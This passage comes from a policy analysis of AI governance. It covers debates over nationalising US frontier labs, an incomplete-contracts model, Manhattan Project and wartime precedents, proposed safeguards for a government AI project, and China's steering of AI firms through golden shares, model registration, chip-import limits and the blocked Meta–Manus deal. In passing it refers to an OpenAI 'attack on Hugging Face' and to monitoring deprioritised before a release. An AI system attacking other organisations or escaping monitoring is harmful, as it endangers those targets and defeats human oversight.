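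Supporters reply that a private lab far ahead of its rivals would also concentrate power, in the hands of unelected people. Congress can investigate a public project, and courts can order it to stop. This argument would be strong if one company were about to pull far ahead. But at the end of 2026, several American firms still compete at the frontier, so merging them would create a concentration of power that does not yet exist.

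### Talent and innovation

R Street's Adam Thierer opposes both full and soft nationalisation. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas a government that owns part of an industry has to decide in advance which firms and technical methods to support. If four labs each had an independent 30% chance of finding an important new method in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76%. A single project that followed only one lab's approach would have a 30% chance. Its director could fund four separate teams, but would have to resist closing the ones that looked least promising.

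A government project might also lose researchers. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, far below what leading labs pay. Security rules would exclude many foreign researchers, and others might refuse military work, as some Google employees did over Project Maven.

A government project could solve the pay problem by employing researchers through contractors, which can pay more than the civil service. Most scientists at America's nuclear weapons laboratories are employed this way. Some researchers who fear a commercial race might prefer a cautious public project. Thierer would instead address the dangers of AI through broad taxes and generally applicable regulations. These would preserve competition, but they would not by themselves protect a lab from a foreign intelligence service.

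### The Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model

The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked in 1997 when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private firm. Their main example was prisons. A contract can specify the number of cells and meals, but not every aspect of how guards should treat prisoners. The contract is therefore incomplete, and whoever owns the prison has the right to decide what the contract leaves open, known as the residual control right.

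In the model, a manager can put effort into finding ways to cut costs at some loss of quality, and ways to improve quality. A private owner can cut costs without asking permission and keeps the savings. To be paid for a quality improvement, he has to bargain with the government, and they split its value equally. A public manager needs approval for any change. The government could carry out part of his idea without him, so he can bargain only over the part that depends on him.

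Suppose finding a cost cut takes $40 million worth of effort, and the cut saves $100 million but reduces quality by the equivalent of $70 million. Finding a quality improvement also takes $40 million worth of effort, and the improvement is worth $100 million after implementation costs. Suppose also that half the value of any idea depends on the public manager, so he receives a quarter of the value.

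| Net gain from the search | Cost cut | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Society | −$10 million | $60 million |
| Private owner | $60 million | $10 million |
| Public manager | −$32.5 million | −$15 million |

The private owner looks for both the harmful cost cut and the valuable quality improvement. A public manager looks for neither, so society avoids the cost cut but loses the improvement. Even the private owner does too little for quality, because he receives only half of the improvement's $100 million value. If the improvement took $60 million of effort, society would still gain $40 million, but he would not look for it because his share would be only $50 million.

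The general model lets the manager choose how much effort to spend. Effort *e* on cost cutting saves c(*e*) and lowers quality by b(*e*), while effort *i* on quality adds β(*i*). Each decision-maker keeps going until another dollar of effort brings in exactly one more dollar:

- Society's best choice satisfies c′(*e*) − b′(*e*) = 1 and β′(*i*) = 1.
- The private owner's choice satisfies c′(*e*) = 1 and β′(*i*)/2 = 1. He ignores the damage to quality, so he cuts costs too much.
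- The public manager's choice satisfies λ(c′(*e*) − b′(*e*))/2 = 1 and λβ′(*i*)/2 = 1, where λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on him. He does too little of both.

Public provision is therefore better when innovation matters little and cost cutting does serious harm that a contract cannot prevent. Private provision is better when innovation matters a great deal, or when contracts and competition protect quality. Hart and his colleagues thought there was a very strong case for publicly run armed forces and police, and a strong case for private weapons production.

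A frontier lab has features of both. It depends on innovation, as a weapons maker does, but no contract can list every precaution it should take. The OpenAI executives who put a release date ahead of better monitoring made the kind of choice the model identifies as a danger. The model also gives an unexpected argument for public ownership. If leading AI researchers are nearly impossible to replace, λ is close to 1, and they have almost as much reason to improve quality in a public lab as in a private one, provided the government is allowed to reward them.

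The model fits a frontier lab badly in other ways. It assumes that the government is the customer, whereas AI firms mostly sell to businesses and consumers. Those customers pay for more capable AI but pay little for safeguards that protect strangers, so the firm has more reason to improve its product, and less reason to develop safeguards, than the model predicts. The model also assumes that each side can see the effects of a change and bargain over it, but officials may not know that a lab has cut back its tests. In its basic form, the model assumes that the government wants what is good for society, which leaves out the main objection to a single project.

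### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at 2026 prices, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The government owned the factories and the results, but private organisations did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory.

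DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so it could not keep any savings. The physicists' design for the first Hanford reactor called for about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's cautious engineers built it with 2,004. Soon after the reactor started in September 1944, an unexpected by-product stopped the nuclear reaction, and the extra tubes provided enough fuel to overcome it. This fits the Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model well, since a contractor who cannot keep savings has no reason to sacrifice quality for them.

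The project is also a partial answer to Thierer. Its leaders did not know which method of producing bomb material would work, so they pursued several at once. But they had a fixed goal and an almost unlimited budget, whereas a frontier lab has to keep finding new goals, many of them from its customers.

The project is a weaker precedent for security and democratic control. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. The project was much better hidden from Congress, where only a few members knew what they were funding. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Public ownership did not protect people living nearby either. The government still spends billions of dollars a year cleaning up radioactive waste at Hanford, much of it from the Cold War.

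The Manhattan Project continued after the threat that had prompted it was gone. Scientists had urged the US government to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test.

### Wartime control of railways and telephones

In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways, which could not clear the war supplies piling up on their way to eastern ports. Congress had authorised wartime control the year before, and it later guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the three years before the takeover. Officials ran the lines as one system, shared terminals among companies and cut duplicate passenger services. The jams eased during 1918, but wages and other costs rose faster than fares, and the government had lost more than $1.1 billion by the time it returned the railways in March 1920. Railway unions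 wanted public ownership, but Congress chose private ownership with stricter regulation.

Wilson also put the telephone network under the Post Office in August 1918, again with authority from Congress. The companies' managers stayed and ran it much as before. The Post Office raised long-distance rates and began charging customers for new connections, but the government lost more than $10 million. It returned the network after a year.

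These cases show that the United States can take over a large industry, compensate its owners and give it back. The railways also show that central control can solve a coordination problem that competing firms have failed to solve. Neither takeover is a good test of whether the state can innovate, because the government needed existing trains and telephones to run smoothly. A railway still has its track after 26 months, but an AI lab could lose its best researchers in that time and fall several model generations behind.

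### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safeguards for a project under direct government control. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

Several of the safeguards are meant to bring bad news to the project's leaders. Technical teams would report to them at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever the teams increased computing power by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff could also object anonymously through a representative, and the project would have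 to record and resolve each objection.

Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Before moving to a new stage, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or to give an existing one more freedom to act. Internal auditors would check how the project handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

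The other safeguards deal with rival states and with AI that speeds up AI research. One group would track foreign projects and plan for crises such as the theft of model weights or a military threat. Another group would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement, perhaps through controls built into chips. The board would also limit how much research the project could hand over to AI systems.

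These measures address the danger that staff notice a problem and nobody acts, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. They are less convincing as protection against a president who wants to misuse the project. Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the crises to plan for, but the planners would work inside the project. The board could be a stronger check because its authority would come from Congress. But if the president can dismiss its members at will, he can replace anyone who votes to stop him.

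## How China steers its AI firms

Chinese AI firms' interests can conflict with the state's, even though the Communist Party can compel the firms to obey. If ByteDance always wanted what the government wanted, officials would not need to decide how many Nvidia chips it may buy. The Party's interest in staying in power is also distinct from the security and welfare of China's people, so a company that obeys the government does not necessarily serve the country.

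### The instruments and their legal basis

The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering". Officials have so many ways to influence a private company that they seldom need to take it over. Some of these powers are set out in law, while others are closer to advice that is risky for a company to ignore.

| Instrument | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Golden shares | Agreements with individual companies. Rules from 2017 provide for them in online news |
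| Party committees | Company law |
| Model registration | Binding rules since August 2023 |
| State investment funds | Investment contracts |
| Military-civil fusion | National policy, backed by separate laws on intelligence and defence |
| Limits on staff travel | Law for exit bans, informal advice for the rest |
| Review of foreign takeovers | Law, with no appeal |
| Limits on buying Nvidia chips | Case-by-case approval and private guidance |

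The state holds **golden shares** in some firms, usually 1% of a subsidiary that has important Chinese licences rather than of the parent company. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. The social network Weibo told its investors that a similar 1% shareholder could appoint a director with a veto over some content decisions. Golden shares were designed for media companies, but they matter for AI because ByteDance is also one of China's largest model developers.

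**Party committees.** The Party's rules call for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to provide what the branch needs for its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A committee in a private company has no such formal role, but it can pass information to officials and put pressure on managers to follow policy.

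**Model registration.** A developer must register any chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. The rules call this a filing, but it works like a licence because the service cannot open without it. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer tests the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Much of the testing concerns political content, so it protects the Party more clearly than it protects the public from a cyberattack. Models that a firm uses only internally are exempt, so registration would not have covered a case like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

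**State investment funds.** Central and local governments buy shares in AI companies through funds, including a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) set up in January 2025. In return, a fund can ask for a board seat or for the company to open an office in the fund's city.

**Military-civil fusion** is a policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between the armed forces and civilian organisations. It does not by itself oblige a lab to build weapons, but a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but did not publish the evidence.

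**Limits on staff travel.** Chinese law lets the authorities bar citizens, on national security grounds, from leaving the country. Informal limits affect more people. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia's chips

After DeepSeek's R1 model made it famous in January 2025, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Huawei's for inference (running a finished model), and postponed the release. This account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times,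 according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). If it is accurate, the attempt to train on Huawei's chips set DeepSeek back several months.

Beijing used firmer methods when Washington allowed sales of the more powerful H200. In January 2026 Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 of the chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters sources cited in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips* reported that DeepSeek had also received approval, but that officials had not settled the conditions. In May Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales in China.

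In July officials told the companies that they could buy some Nvidia H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The companies could use the H200s only for training and had to run their models on Chinese chips, according to a Korean report by 권 (2026), *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*. DeepSeek had reached the same arrangement by trial and error a year earlier.

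By November, several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains that regulators had told buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

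So Beijing mostly prevailed, and the companies lost time as a result. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 chips take about four months to reach California's threshold for a frontier model, while the 100,000 that each company's American licence reportedly allowed would take 12 days. Companies that rent computing power abroad lose less time.

The chip numbers come mainly from unnamed sources, but named people have confirmed that Beijing held back imports. Nvidia's finance chief said in May that she did not know whether China would let any chips in. The same month, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Beijing was stopping purchases to keep investment in its own chip industry, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Chinese officials have also cited cybersecurity.

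The policy could still be good for China, because a developer that buys from Nvidia ignores how its order would have helped Huawei. Suppose Nvidia chips would save the developer $300 million, but an order with Huawei would teach Huawei's engineers enough to save other Chinese firms $500 million. The developer chooses Nvidia, and China is $200 million worse off. If the lessons were worth only $100 million, forcing the developer to buy from Huawei would cost China $200 million. Officials have to guess how much the lessons are worth, and DeepSeek's failed training runs suggest that in 2025 they overestimated what Huawei's chips could do. The later exception for training looks like a correction. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) describe it as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

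### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, which carry out tasks such as research with little human input. It began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Its founders wanted to sell, but Beijing wanted to keep its technology and staff from coming under American control.

In March 2026 Chinese regulators called two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus through its office for reviewing foreign investment (BNN Bloomberg, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). The one-line announcement gave no reasons beyond "laws and regulations" (Crellin, *China blocks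 Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

Manus was by then a Singapore company with an American owner, and Singapore said the affair had broken none of its laws. Beijing's leverage probably came from having the founders in China. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August, Chinese officials reportedly planned to let the founders travel again and told Manus that its business would not suffer once it separated from Meta (now財經, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*). Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought the company back for $2 billion, and the founders resumed control on 1 September, according to the Chinese business outlet 财新网 (*Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026).

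Beijing got what it wanted within five months of its order. The effect on Manus is harder to judge. In October the company raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That is about twice what Meta paid, so the block did not destroy the company. But its annualised revenue had grown from $100 million at the time of the purchase to about $500 million by June, according to a report cited in *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (AsiaOne, 2026). Meta had paid about 20 times annualised revenue, while the October investors paid at most about eight times. Slower expected growth may explain some of that drop, as may the risk that Beijing will again decide who can buy the company.

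The order, the separation and the October fundraising are public, but the claims about the travel ban, the buyback price and the $4 billion valuation come from press reports.

### Free release of model weights

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and their interests have mostly coincided with the state's in doing so. A free model attracts programmers and foreign customers to a company that few people outside China would otherwise try. Beijing gains influence abroad, and its national plans encourage open-source AI. The Cairo Review adds that American restrictions make Chinese models more attractive, because a foreign company that has downloaded the weights need not worry that Washington will cut off its access.

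Beijing gives up some control in return. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. The registration rules could not prevent this because they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

Companies and the state may conflict more sharply as models improve. A company might want to release a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, while officials fear that criminals will use it against Chinese banks. Chinese standards bodies listed misuse of open models as a risk in their 2025 safety framework. Conversely, a company might want to charge for its best model while the state wants everyone to have it.

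So far the developers have largely done as they wished, and in early December 2026 the best open-weight model was still Chinese. Model releases are easy to verify, but it is much less clear whether officials have privately delayed or prevented others.

### Evidence on state money and party influence

The best evidence on state investors comes from an experiment that the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu published in 2024. They showed invented profiles of possible investors, with randomly chosen characteristics, to managers of Chinese private equity and venture capital firms. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their answers to match them with real investors. The participants, who included investors as well as managers, handled nearly $1 trillion in total. On average, the private managers disliked investors with government ties, and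 the most successful managers disliked them most. Their main worry was political interference in decisions.

Because the profiles were random, some other feature of state investors is unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment measured what fund managers preferred, not how the companies they funded performed. An AI founder who needs a data centre permit might value a government investor more.

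A study by Martin Beraja and colleagues (2024) of Chinese government venture funds is more favourable to the state. The funds tended to choose companies that looked weaker than those backed by private funds, but the companies went on to produce more software, and private investors often invested in them after the state did. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the investment from the funds' skill in finding companies that would have grown anyway.

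There is less evidence on party committees. Eric Chang and Sonia Wong (2004) surveyed companies listed in Shanghai and found worse financial performance where party committees had more power over decisions. Most of those companies were state-controlled, and the Party may also have intervened more in companies that were already struggling. The result is weak evidence about a private AI lab twenty years later. Golden shares are even harder to study because the state has taken them in only a few large companies, which it chose for their influence.

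Chinese firms do not seem to need state ownership to win military AI work. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two, nearly three-quarters were firms and universities outside the traditional defence sector, and the firms among them reported no state ownership. The armed forces can apparently buy much of what they want through ordinary contracts. However, the sample leaves out secret contracts, and supplying the armed forces with software differs from giving them a frontier model.

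### Who decides when firm and state disagree

In the United States, it is often unclear whether the government or the firm will prevail until a court rules. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued, winning in one court and losing in another. Throughout the dispute, it kept selling Claude to other customers, and its directors remained free to travel and to criticise the government.

Chinese officials have the final say over AI companies. The foreign investment law makes the outcome of a security review final, so Manus could not appeal. American companies face a similar limit, since courts can require a fair procedure but have little power to review a president's decision to block a foreign takeover. The two countries differ more on other kinds of government decisions. No Chinese AI company has publicly fought an order as Anthropic did, and a company that received only private advice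 about chips would have no written decision to challenge.

Chinese firms still have influence before a decision is final. They can explain how a policy would hurt them, comply slowly or, like DeepSeek, try what officials suggest and show that it doesn't work. Officials listen because they need the companies to succeed.

The Cairo Review names five circumstances in which Beijing might take harder measures:

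- a lab that had become indispensable resisted state guidance
- a model caused a serious safety or political incident
- a war or an acute crisis broke out, for example over Taiwan
- an American lab crossed a dangerous threshold while China depended on firms whose incentives did not match the state's
- labs moved too much of their computing abroad

Even then it expects tighter licensing, compulsory access for the government and control over computing power before any formal takeover.

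### Whether control is an advantage

Those who see Beijing's control as a strength point out that the government can address problems that companies ignore. It can give Huawei customers while its chips are still inferior, stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a promising firm, and build computing centres for developers that could not afford their own. State contracts can also help a company improve its commercial products. In a 2023 study of Chinese facial-recognition firms, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that police contracts offering access to a lot of surveillance video led firms to write more commercial software than contracts offering little. The surveillance that helped the industry also reduced the privacy of the people filmed.

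The opposite view is that founders and investors take fewer risks when officials can take away their reward. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the decision would chill the Chinese AI sector. If a founder hopes to sell her company for $2 billion, but there is a one-in-four chance that officials will block the sale and leave her with a $1.2 billion offer, her average payoff from success falls by 10%, to $1.8 billion. That loss might not stop her from starting a company, but the prospect of being unable to leave the country might.

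The Cairo Review also warns of gradual "over-steering", in which reporting duties and official priorities could slow a lab's research. It warns of the opposite risk in the United States, where firms could keep too much autonomy until a crisis forces a rushed intervention.

China's record fits both views. Its best open model was only about three months behind the leading American ones in December 2026, so control has not stopped Chinese labs from competing. But private AI investment in China is less than a twentieth of that in the United States. Fear of the state explains only part of that gap, since the United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI, and state funds may have replaced some private money.

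Neither figure would include the founders whom the Manus decision deterred. Some may now keep their companies in China from the start, as Beijing wants, and others may leave before they have anything for Beijing to review. Manus itself was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing in 2027 at the earliest.
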